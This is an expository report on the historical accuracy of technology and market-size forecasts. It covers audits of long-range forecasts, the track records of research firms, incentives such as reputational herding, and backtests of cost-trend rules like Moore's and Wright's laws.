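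Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The longer forecasts did far worse even though the rule allowed them more error. A two-year forecast had to be right to within about seven months, and a twenty-year forecast to within six years.

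Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. A market-size forecast has to predict whether and when a technology will arrive, and also how much customers will spend on it, which this audit did not score.

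Vague wording makes such audits difficult. In a related 2012 study for the US Defense Department, Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with the actual level of about 370. He also cites a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is true or false depending on what "reliable" means. Open Philanthropy paid the same researchers for a follow-up audit of long-range forecasts, and Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from as well.

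### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed those forecasts in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

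Judges found that about 45% of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list in *The Year 2000* had come true. Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener expected 90% to 95% to come true, which would make them very overconfident. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

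About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright suggested that computing and communications equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could follow the trend.

That is encouraging for anyone forecasting information technology, but a correct forecast of this kind doesn't establish how large the market will be. Two people in 1967 could both have expected businesses everywhere to use computers, yet made sales forecasts that differed by a factor of ten. The mobile phone forecasters of the 1980s knew that people would buy the phones but were wrong about how many would.

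### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti audited 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that armies would have in 2020. The forecasts came from five authors, one of whom had written a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, the system had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country.

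The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and it matches Albright's split between computing and everything else.

Kott and Perconti conclude that forecasts for twenty years or more can be accurate enough to guide research spending. Their score is more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts, but much of the gap probably comes from different scoring rules. If a 1996 forecast said a robot scout would be available in 2020 and one appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the robot appeared before their window opened in 2013.

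Other choices by Kott and Perconti also raised the score. They left out statements too vague to assess and removed caveats from the rest. Their combined list also contains opposite forecasts. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms, so one had to be right. Kott and Perconti worked for the Army Research Laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful.

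### Forecasts in the business press

Marketing professor Steven Schnaars reviewed forecasts of growth markets in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. Only about 20% of the technology forecasts in it proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Flawed Forecasts*. The reviewer says they "promised bright futures and went nowhere", so the book may over-represent failures.

Short-term forecasts for established industries did much better. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* covers the magazine's yearly outlooks from 1978, and 80% of them were right about an industry's general direction over the coming year. The specific forecasts were more accurate on average than a naive method in all five industries examined. That comparison matters more than the 80%, because a forecaster who always predicted growth would also be right in most years.

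### Forecasters who score themselves

In 1997 Gartner checked 400 of its own "strategic planning assumptions" from 1992, which are statements about where technology is heading that clients use in their plans. It found that 71% had been accurate, according to Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* Accuracy ranged from 68% for business applications to 73% for platforms and operating systems.

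Computerworld pointed out that a firm can be right every time by stating the obvious in general terms. Gartner thought that 71% showed a good balance between obvious and difficult statements, but a client would need to see the 400 statements to judge that. The percentage also leaves out whatever the firm did not predict. Meta Group, a rival, did not mention the web in its summary of global networking strategies for a 1993 conference, and an omission like that would not lower the percentage.

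Computerworld also compared old briefing notes from several firms with what had happened by 1998. The firms had done well on mainframes and data storage but less well in new or fast-changing areas. In 1996 IDC expected shipments of Novell's NetWare, an office network system, to grow 25% in 1997, but they fell 9.4%. IDC also forecast that the world market for computer chips would reach $300 billion in two years. That was about 2.4 times the actual 1998 figure of about $125 billion, which was low partly because of the Asian financial crisis.

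Nucleus Research claimed a better record than Gartner's. In *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, its chief executive, Campbell (2015), said that 94.2% of its 120 predictions over twelve years, or 113, were right. Campbell challenged other firms to publish their records too, but did not explain how Nucleus decided that a prediction had come true. Nucleus also made an average of ten predictions a year, so it could choose safe ones.

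| Forecasts | Who scored them | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues: dated technological events | The researchers | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Albright: 100 innovations by 2000 | Eight experts | Average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti: 81 military technologies by 2020 | Ten Army scientists | Tested, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
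| Gartner: 400 assumptions from 1992 | Gartner | Gartner's own judgement | 71% |
| Nucleus: 120 predictions | Nucleus | No rule given | 94% |

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on the judge. Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions, counting as correct 12 that were off by a year or two. The blogger Luu checked a list of predictions cited in an article that repeated this claim, and scored it at 7%. Luu may be a strict judge, but some of the misses are clear. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year.

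Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their results. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and several others' predictions were too vague to score. By contrast, the futurist Andy Hines's blog, Hinesight, gives Hines and his colleagues a score of about 67%.

### Established and new markets for disk drives

Disk drives provide a more direct test of market forecasts. The yearly *Disk/Trend Report* listed every model on sale, and manufacturers gave its editors their sales by product, so the editors knew the base year's sales unusually well. Each edition forecast sales for the next four years. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen compared the forecasts for five new kinds of drive with the number manufacturers shipped in the first four years.

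| New drive | Main buyers | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 14-inch Winchester | Same as for the previous generation | 7% |
| 2.5-inch | Same as for the previous generation | 8% |
| 3.5-inch | New | 35% |
| 5.25-inch | New | 265% |
| 1.8-inch | New, mostly outside computing | 550% |

Christensen measured the errors as a percentage of the forecast, so any error above 100% must be an underestimate. Manufacturers shipped about 3.7 times as many 5.25-inch drives as forecast and 6.5 times as many 1.8-inch drives. Over four years, these errors are equivalent to unforeseen growth of 38% and 60% a year, as bad as the worst forecasts for mobile phones and internet users. The editors used the same methods for all five drives, including interviews with leading customers, trend analysis and economic modelling. These methods worked for drives with existing customers but mostly failed for drives that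 needed new ones.

This sample of five drives is small and leaves out a new drive that sold far less than expected. In 1991 Hewlett-Packard (HP) began work on a 1.3-inch drive called Kittyhawk for handheld computers. Its managers required $150 million in revenue within three years, and a market research firm predicted large demand. But few people bought handheld computers, and in its first two years Kittyhawk sold a fraction of the forecast. Its main buyers made products that HP had not planned for, such as Japanese word processors and miniature cash registers. Makers of video game consoles later asked for large numbers of a cheaper version.

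Christensen used the disk-drive figures to support his theory of disruptive innovation, in which a simpler, cheaper product first sells to customers the leading companies ignore, then improves until it takes over those companies' market. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a test of 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. Researchers interviewed experts on each case without mentioning the theory until the end, and only 7 cases fitted all four of its main elements. Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa (2013) found that whether a disk drive's progress looks disruptive on Christensen's graph depends on the unit of the vertical axis.

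Christensen's own predictions from disruption theory were unreliable. He and his colleague Joseph Bower warned that companies that stayed with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch ones. Manufacturers later stopped making 1.8-inch drives, although early sales had been 6.5 times the forecast. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple and the crisis of disruption*, adds that in 2006 Christensen thought Apple's iPod would soon be finished.

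These failures concern which companies and products win, which does not affect the *Disk/Trend* comparison. Shaw raises a more relevant objection in *The Technology Industry and Clayton Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen held that nobody can know the uses of a disruptive product in advance. Shaw, who worked on personal computers at HP, replies that by the mid-1980s buyers were telling market researchers that they wanted compatibility with IBM's machines. He also argues that ordinary testing would have exposed the poor handwriting recognition of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. So some of the uncertainty about new markets comes from companies that ignore their customers. But Shaw does not examine disk drives, and it is easier to learn what buyers want than to forecast how many buyers there will be.

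### Booms that did not arrive on time

Forecasters have also expected booms that came late or never came. In 1999 Gartner forecast that application service providers, companies that rented out software over the internet, would be a $25 billion market by 2004. Information Age's *The Tech Sector Analysts* reports that the market collapsed within about two years and was worth only a fraction of the forecast. Customers did eventually rent software on a large scale, spending about $100 billion on software as a service in 2020 by Gartner's estimate. Gartner was right about the product but roughly a decade early, and some companies went bankrupt in the meantime.

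In 2010 and 2011 the network equipment makers Ericsson and Cisco forecast 50 billion connected devices by 2020. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21.7 billion at the end of that year, including phones and computers. Spread over the years from 2011, the error is about 10% a year, no worse than in many forecasts of successful markets, and the number of devices grew quickly. By 2015 Ericsson had cut its forecast for 2020 to 26 billion, so a company that followed the revisions would have been warned that the original figure was too high.

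Forecasts for the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds for work and leisure, were further off. In early 2022, soon after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Gartner predicted that a quarter of people, or about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026. Roblox, one of the largest platforms that might count as a metaverse, had about 150 million daily users in autumn 2025, and many of them would not have called it one. In June 2022 McKinsey forecast that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value by 2030. That date is still to come, but Meta's virtual-reality division took in only about $2 billion in 2024 and lost more than $17 billion.

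These three are famous failures too, so they cannot give a failure rate either.

### How often technical trends break sharply

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. Its *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020) measures a jump in years of ordinary progress:

Size of jump = (new level − level expected from the trend) ÷ yearly progress on the old trend

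AI Impacts examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the longest ship in the world had been growing by half a metre a year, a new ship 50 metres longer than the trend predicted would count as a 100-year jump. This measure makes jumps look larger in trends that had been moving slowly. The sample also probably contains more jumps than a random one would, because the group had asked the public to suggest examples of sudden progress.

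A jump in performance need not produce a jump in sales. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any ship before it and lost money for its owners. Mobile phones became smaller and less expensive over many years without any one such jump, yet their market grew far beyond its forecasts. So the frequency of technical jumps is weak evidence of how often a market will break from its trend.

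### Whether forecasts are usually too high or too low

In the audits of events, the most common error was predicting something that did not happen by the forecast date. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had not appeared by 2000. In the dated forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored, timing errors were evenly split between too early and too late, so forecasters seem to be more optimistic about whether an event will happen than about when. *Analyzing and forecasting world markets*, an essay reviewing 1973 market forecasts for 1980, describes a "built-in bias to issue optimistic projections."

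But these audits are better at finding optimism than pessimism. They start from written forecasts, so they can identify predicted technologies that never arrived but miss those that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a serious limitation of their own work and of the field, because failing to foresee a weapon can harm a country as much as preparing for the wrong one.

Market-size forecasts have erred in both directions. They were often too high when few people had yet paid for the product, as with handheld computers, application service providers and the metaverse, and often too low once customers were buying in growing numbers, as with mobile phones and cloud infrastructure. This pattern fits many of the best-known cases, but no audit has tested it on a fair sample. Expert systems in the 1980s are an exception, because forecasts were too high even though companies were already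 buying them.

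## Inside the forecasting firms: interviews, methods and incentives

Research firms forecast established markets fairly well and new ones badly, using much the same staff and methods for both. Most of what outsiders know about how these firms work comes from Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh, who have spent more than fifteen years studying industry analysts, who research technology markets at firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester.

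### Whom Pollock and Williams observed

Pollock and Williams came to study industry analysts partly by luck. For almost a year, one of them sat in on a local council in England as it chose a software system, and saw how heavily its staff relied on Gartner. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) combined that episode with a study of how Gartner ranks software vendors and with visits to industry conferences. *Industry Analysts* (Williams and Pollock, 2015) drew on over 100 hours of observation and over 20 interviews with analysts, including Gartner's founder, Gideon Gartner.

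Their book, *After Hype* (2026), lists its fieldwork in an appendix on research design and methods. The researchers spent about 800 hours observing events of the Institute of Industry Analyst Relations, whose members manage technology vendors' dealings with analysts. They also conducted more than 140 interviews, including more than 26 with current or former Gartner analysts, nine at IDC and five at Forrester. Pollock won a seat on the institute's board, which got him into private meetings but also made him part of the trade he was studying.

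Pollock and Williams mainly describe how analysts name markets, rank vendors and make predictions, and say little about the spreadsheets behind a market-size figure. Evidence on these spreadsheets is more limited and comes from the firms' own statements, former analysts and journalists.

### How the work gets done

A traditional research firm such as Ovum interviews many vendors and buyers, builds a database and writes reports from it. Collecting the data is expensive, so the firm has to sell a lot of reports. Williams and Pollock judge these methods good at summarising established trends but less good at spotting a change of direction. Gideon Gartner thought the methods could encourage herd behaviour, and wanted analysts to take explicit positions and provoke their contacts into reacting.

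A Gartner analyst described the firm's analysts to Williams and Pollock as "fast followers not leaders". They pursue a product once it has succeeded and other vendors have entered the market. Forecasters who work this way will recognise a break only after sellers have responded to it.

Another Gartner analyst said that a document took 42 days to publish. Two colleagues and a leader of the research area had to review it, and up to 17 people might comment on something controversial. This should catch careless errors, but the reviewers all work for Gartner, and an unusual forecast probably has to convince more of them than an ordinary one. Forrester seems to have reviewed predictions less strictly. Its analyst Renee Murphy told Tech Monitor that someone predicting their own market is "pretty much left alone".

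Pollock and Williams found that analysts defended their market definitions and vendor rankings but not their looser predictions. At one conference, a Gartner analyst read old predictions to more than 200 people and asked for a show of hands. One, from 1996, was that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few hands went up, people laughed, and the analyst's standing did not seem to suffer. Market-size forecasts probably fall between the rankings and the loose predictions. They are precise enough to check, but by the target year the firm has replaced them several times.

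### What buyers say they will buy

Duncan Chapple, a former analyst, thinks most firms rely too much on buyers' statements about their own future spending. In *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken*, he compares these statements to his own predictions of how often he will go to the gym. Chad Huston, a forecaster of IT services, used service companies' financial reports to sort them into ten groups. None of the groups was growing by more than 5% a year, yet some research firms were forecasting about 7% for the whole sector.

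Chapple was advertising a webinar and did not name the firms or show their surveys, so this is weak evidence about the cause. The gap is also small, because growth of 7% instead of 5% makes a market 10% larger after five years, far less than the misses on mobile phones or online trade.

Surveys should predict sales less accurately for new products. In *When do purchase intentions predict sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (2007) found that people's stated intentions tracked their purchases better for existing products than new ones, over short periods than long ones, and for particular brands than whole categories. A five-year forecast for a new category has all three disadvantages. Forrester's $2.7 trillion forecast of online business trade, which drew on executives' plans, is an example.

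Surveys can also make a forecast too low, because they can't reach buyers nobody has thought of, such as those outside computing who bought most of the 1.8-inch disk drives.

The firms can reply that surveys are only one of their sources. Gartner also draws on clients' questions to its analysts and on its industry contacts. In *Prediction affliction* (Hartstein, 2016), analysts say that a forecast, unlike a prediction, starts from hard data such as revenue or shipments. Such data helps with a product already on sale, but when hardly anybody has bought a product, there is little revenue to analyse and forecasters have to rely on what people tell them.

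### Figures from vendors

Research firms need vendors' help because published accounts often don't show sales by product. Chapple says some forecasts also reflect "behind-the-scenes nudges" from vendors with optimistic expectations. Vendors can mislead forecasters without being dishonest. When INPUT asked AI companies in 1985 how fast they expected to grow, most of them probably believed their answers.

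Vendors also pay for research. A critic quoted by Williams and Pollock points out that every company Gartner covers is a customer or could become one, whereas a newspaper does not hope to sell something to everyone it writes about. Bob Weiler, who had run the research firm Giga, told Information Age that a few firms "blatantly can be bought off". Stan Dolberg of Forrester said he had seen rival analysts selling on behalf of clients at trade shows. But both men worked for competitors of the firms they accused, and neither was talking about a market-size forecast.

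Analysts at the large firms insist on their independence. Ovum's research director told Williams and Pollock that the largest firms try to earn 80% of their revenue from subscriptions, which makes them less dependent on any one contract. Gartner has an ombudsman, modelled on those at newspapers, to handle questions about its objectivity. Dave Cadoff, a marketing consultant who has written a book about analysts, told Information Age that vendors must back up whatever they say, and that analysts trust customers more.

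These safeguards should work against pressure from one vendor, but they do little to correct a mistake all the vendors share. In 1985 nearly everyone selling expert systems expected a boom, so interviewing more of them would have made the forecast look better supported without making it more accurate.

### One team for each market

Analysts also decide what counts as a market. Pollock (2012) argues in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* that analysts stifle novelty partly by naming and defining new technologies. One analyst told the researchers that naming a market draws a box, and the firm can then attach revenue, a size and a growth rate to whatever is inside.

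A product that Gartner did not cover lost out in the council's software purchase. The council wanted a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which tracks an organisation's dealings with its customers, and it favoured a young company that Pollock and Williams call NewVendor. Gartner's analysts in Britain and America had never heard of the company, and Gartner advised against the purchase. NewVendor replied that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the fact that it was unknown. The council dropped NewVendor anyway.

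Gartner once had a single category for CRM software, but clients rarely wanted the whole suite, so it switched to 16 published categories and tracked 48 sub-markets internally. Each published category could have its own analyst, and one analyst thought a buyer might have to speak to eight colleagues to get an answer. Gartner considered a sub-market ready to publish once it had about 20 established vendors. At Forrester, an analyst decided to split a category in two because its chart had room for only about 15 vendors.

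These categories are mainly for comparing vendors, and market-size forecasts may use different boundaries. But the same division of labour would explain why forecasters overlook products that cross boundaries. Suppose a research firm has one analyst for delivery vans, one for bicycles and one for courier services. Business cargo bikes would be a minor threat to the first market, a niche in the second and a cost saving in the third. Each analyst could make a sensible forecast without anyone forecasting the market for cargo bikes.

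The firms have good reasons for their categories. Gartner's analysts chose its 16 categories because clients asked about them most, and stable definitions let clients compare one year with the next. Gartner also says its forecasts explain how trends will play out in adjacent markets. Murphy described another remedy, which is to include people from other fields in the forecasting group. She thinks they improve the forecast because they know less about the subject.

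### Why large numbers sell

Information Age reports that the simplest explanation for inflated forecasts is that a bigger number makes research on a new technology easier to sell. An analyst told Pollock and Williams's team that after a firm publishes a report on a new, fast-growing sector, the phone doesn't stop ringing. The callers are vendors who want to be included, and some may become customers.

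Firms have less reason to advertise a cut. Michael Dornan, who spent 20 years at Gartner, recalled reviewing a draft that lowered a forecast for the "umpteenth consecutive quarter" and suggesting that it should perhaps not admit this. Chapple quotes the remark, but it is unclear from it whether Gartner took the suggestion. A client who saw only the latest figure would not know that the recent changes had all been cuts.

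Analysts usually take offence at the idea that they inflate numbers to sell reports, and their forecasts are not uniformly optimistic. According to Computerworld, Gartner told clients in 1996 that network computers, cheap office machines that relied on a central server, would appeal to only a small fraction of office workers. That forecast was right. According to Tech Monitor, Gartner projected the sharpest fall in PC shipments in history in early 2009, but later that year it reported the strongest growth in seven years. Some clients will pay for warnings, and a research firm has to issue a few to be credible.

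### Being wrong in company

Pressure from colleagues and clients can also keep a forecast too low. Suppose every published forecast puts a market at $10 billion in five years. One analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the market will break from its trend and reach $30 billion, and otherwise expects $10 billion. The table shows how many clients the analyst gains or loses in each case.

| Analyst publishes | Market reaches $10bn | Market reaches $30bn |
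|---|---|---|
| $10bn, like everyone else | +1 | −1 |
| $30bn, alone | −10 | +3 |

Publishing $10 billion loses the analyst 0.2 clients on average (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1), while publishing $30 billion loses 2.2 (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10). The analyst therefore publishes $10 billion, which is probably wrong, because clients forgive a mistake that everyone made. With these payoffs, the analyst would need to be 73% sure of a break before publishing $30 billion.

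Economists call this reputational herding, a theory Scharfstein and Stein set out in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). It also explains why forecasts move slowly. An analyst who publishes $12 billion risks little because the figure is still close to the other forecasts. If the other analysts follow, $14 billion is safe the next year. Forecasts then rise together in small steps, even though some of the analysts expected $30 billion from the start.

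The best evidence comes from financial analysts, whose forecasts of company earnings are easy to score. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared analysts whose forecasts were equally accurate. Among those who strayed from the consensus, inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs. Inexperienced analysts also kept their forecasts closer to the consensus.

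Nobody seems to have tested technology market forecasts for herding. IDC's and Gartner's forecasts for Windows Phone were nearly identical and far too high, which looks like herding, but both firms were also reacting to the same news about Nokia, which could explain the similarity on its own.

### Being right alone

Some forecasters gain by publishing forecasts that differ from their peers'. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose employers reward them both for accuracy and for the publicity they earn when they are right. Publicity is worth less when others share it, so a forecaster may deliberately publish something other than their best estimate.

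Suppose 20 forecasters agree that the economy has a 50% chance of growing by 3% next year, a 25% chance of growing by 2% and a 25% chance of growing by 4%. Those who turn out to be right will share publicity worth $100,000. If all 20 publish 3%, each gets $2,500 on average. A forecaster who switches to 4% has a one-in-four chance of getting the whole $100,000, or $25,000 on average. Others will switch too, until ten forecasters say 3%, five say 2% and five say 4%, even though all 20 still hold the same opinion. Each then gets $5,000 on average, and nobody gains by switching again.

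Laster and colleagues used twenty years of forecasts of US economic output to test the theory that forecasters stray from the average forecast to gain publicity. The average beat virtually every individual forecaster, yet many kept straying far from it, and the differences between industries fitted the theory. The result may not carry over to new products, because these forecasters were predicting an economy with a long statistical record.

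This theory could help explain why forecasts of online trade in 2004 differed so widely, although differing definitions account for part of the range. It does not explain why so many were too high, since a very low forecast would also have stood out. Explaining that requires another incentive, such as selling reports on new markets.

Research firms probably have the strongest incentives to forecast high when a market is new. There are few rival forecasts to compare with theirs, and they are trying to interest clients in a subject those clients have not paid for before. Once a market is established, a firm has to explain a forecast that differs greatly from its rivals'.

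Another reason banks stay near the trend is company guidance, a firm's own published outlook for its next quarter or year. Bank analysts who estimate a market by adding up companies' expected sales or spending, as they do for AI spending, usually start from guidance. This works well over a few months, because companies can see their own orders. Analysts who extend the guidance further are assuming that the trend won't break. But Williams and Pollock cite research showing that financial analysts tend to overestimate growth, partly because favourable forecasts help their careers.

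These incentives could explain why forecasts tend to be too high before a market takes off and too low afterwards. But honest forecasters could make the same errors, since nobody has good data on a product before people buy it, and few people expect rapid growth to last.

### The case for an inaccurate forecast

Many forecasters would say that accuracy is the wrong test. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that it matters more whether decision makers can act on a forecast. Vanston, who chaired the forecasting firm Technology Futures, adds that the best forecasts often fail because people act to prevent the predicted outcome. This is a good defence of a forecast that warns of a shortage, but it seldom applies to a forecast that a market will reach $5 billion, because such forecasts are seldom warnings.

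Clients may simply need a common figure. If a phone maker and its screen supplier use the same definition of a smartphone and the same sales forecast, they can negotiate a contract without first arguing about the size of the market. Andrew White, a Gartner analyst quoted by Williams and Pollock, said analysts provide "a commonly agreed and accepted set of truths", which each client then interprets for itself. Gideon Gartner called his firm a "decision-support company", and its clients judge it largely by whether its advice is useful enough for them to renew their subscriptions. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of *After Hype*, similarly argues that analysts' products give uncertainty a structure without removing it.

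Some clients do treat forecasts this way, so one that is wrong by half does them little harm. Greg Morley, head of IT at the British company United Living, told Tech Monitor that he gave analysts' reports little weight in his strategy, though one might occasionally support the case for a project. Another IT chief found predictions useful as background but never specific enough to plan from.

The defence is weaker for a company that has to decide how much to build. A shared figure for Windows phones would have helped Nokia's suppliers agree with one another, but they would all have bought too many parts. A planning figure can still be useful if it is off by a fifth, but not if it is off by a factor of eight. Clients also need to know how far off such figures usually are, which a firm can learn only by reviewing its old forecasts. Murphy said that Forrester reviews its predictions every year.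 Morley had not bought a report in five years, but said he would be keen to subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms had got right and wrong.

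## Backtests: which forecasting methods would have done better

A review of old forecasts, like the one Morley wanted to subscribe to, would show how often research firms were wrong, but not whether anyone could have done better at the time. Finding that out requires a backtest, in which the researcher picks a past year, hides all later data, runs a forecasting method on the rest and compares the result with what happened.

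Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and reported that researchers do not generally agree on a best method. Most of the good evidence concerns costs, because economists have yearly cost figures for dozens of technologies. Backtests of market-size forecasts are much rarer.

### Costs that fall with time

In its general form, Moore's law treats a technology's cost as changing by the same percentage every year:

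C(t) = C₀ × e^(μt)

C₀ is the latest known cost, t is the number of years ahead, and μ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this rule on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each forecast, they calculated the average change from only six years of costs and extended it by up to 20 years. They repeated this from every possible starting year, making 6,391 forecasts.

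They also worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that each year's change is the average plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. The expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is then roughly:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has. The τ term comes from shocks accumulating, and the τ²/m term comes from the difficulty of estimating a trend from a short history. If K is 0.1 and the forecaster has five yearly changes, the typical error is 12% one year ahead and a factor of 1.7 ten years ahead. With 16 yearly changes, the ten-year error falls to a factor of 1.5.

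The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, because years of faster and slower cost declines tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones closely. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

For solar panels, the forecast started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. The trend gives $0.15 in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8, so the likely range is about $0.05 to $0.42. The forecast put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The same trend gives $0.30 for 2023, or about $0.34 in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, well inside the expected range.

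The rule works only for technologies that are getting cheaper, and the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies has stayed roughly flat, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, among them nuclear power and crude oil. They chose which to drop using each technology's full history, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had, so their forecast errors are probably somewhat smaller than a real forecaster's would have been.

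### Costs that fall with production

Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production instead of time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six cost rules on 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts by a small margin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found Wright's law only slightly better than the Moore-type trend on 51 products.

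The two rules give similar forecasts because production of a successful technology usually grows at a steady rate. Over 41 years, cumulative production of solar modules grew by about 37% a year and their price fell by about 11% a year. Dividing the logarithmic rate of price decline (0.121) by that of production growth (0.318) gives 0.38, the exponent b in Wright's law. At that exponent, the price falls by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Both rules describe this history, and their forecasts diverge only when production growth changes. If the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production halved, Wright's law would predict a price fall of 6% a year, while the Moore-type trend would still predict 11%.

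To use Wright's law, a forecaster must know how much the industry will produce, which is close to the number a market-size forecast is supposed to supply. Lafond and colleagues used actual later production in their backtest. A real forecaster has to guess it, so real errors will be larger. Causation also runs both ways, because higher sales lower prices and lower prices increase sales.

The forecaster must also decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), the same learning rate can lead to materially different cost projections, depending on how experience is assumed to spread between regions and types of machine. Suppose one country has built 1 unit of capacity and the rest of the world 9, the country builds 9 more, and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production. If the country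 learns only from its own production, which has grown tenfold, its cost falls by 52%. If everyone learns from everyone, the cost falls by 19%, because world production has grown by only 90%.

A single trend can also combine parts that behave differently. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of onshore wind power into turbines and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the rest has not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. The total therefore approaches a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a forecaster who extended the total in a straight line would miss. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost $43 in 2050. For solar power, where both parts have fallen together, they expect about $8, or $12 to $15 if production growth slows as Wright's law would require.

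### Official projections of solar power

Solar power is the best-measured case of official forecasts trailing a steady trend. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams produced them using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate and inform the UN's climate reports. The projections averaged a fall of 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

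Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year leaves 77% of the starting cost and a fall of 15% leaves 20%, so the average projection for 2020 was nearly four times too high. Even a projected fall of 6% a year would have given a cost 2.7 times too high. Projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, were also consistently above the actual cost. In 2010, researchers used a simple version of Wright's law to make a forecast for 2020 that was far more accurate than any of these projections.

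Many of the official models used Wright's law too, but their builders added limits. A program that minimises costs over a whole century with perfect foresight will build enormous amounts of solar power early to make it cheap. To prevent this, modellers capped how fast solar power could spread and set a floor below which its cost could not fall. Real costs then repeatedly fell below these floors. The caps and floors always pushed the results towards more expensive and scarcer solar power.

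The modellers can fairly reply that their numbers are projections of what would happen under given policies, not forecasts. Way and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the official projections did better on established fuels. But governments plan with these numbers, and some of the assumed policies were very aggressive.

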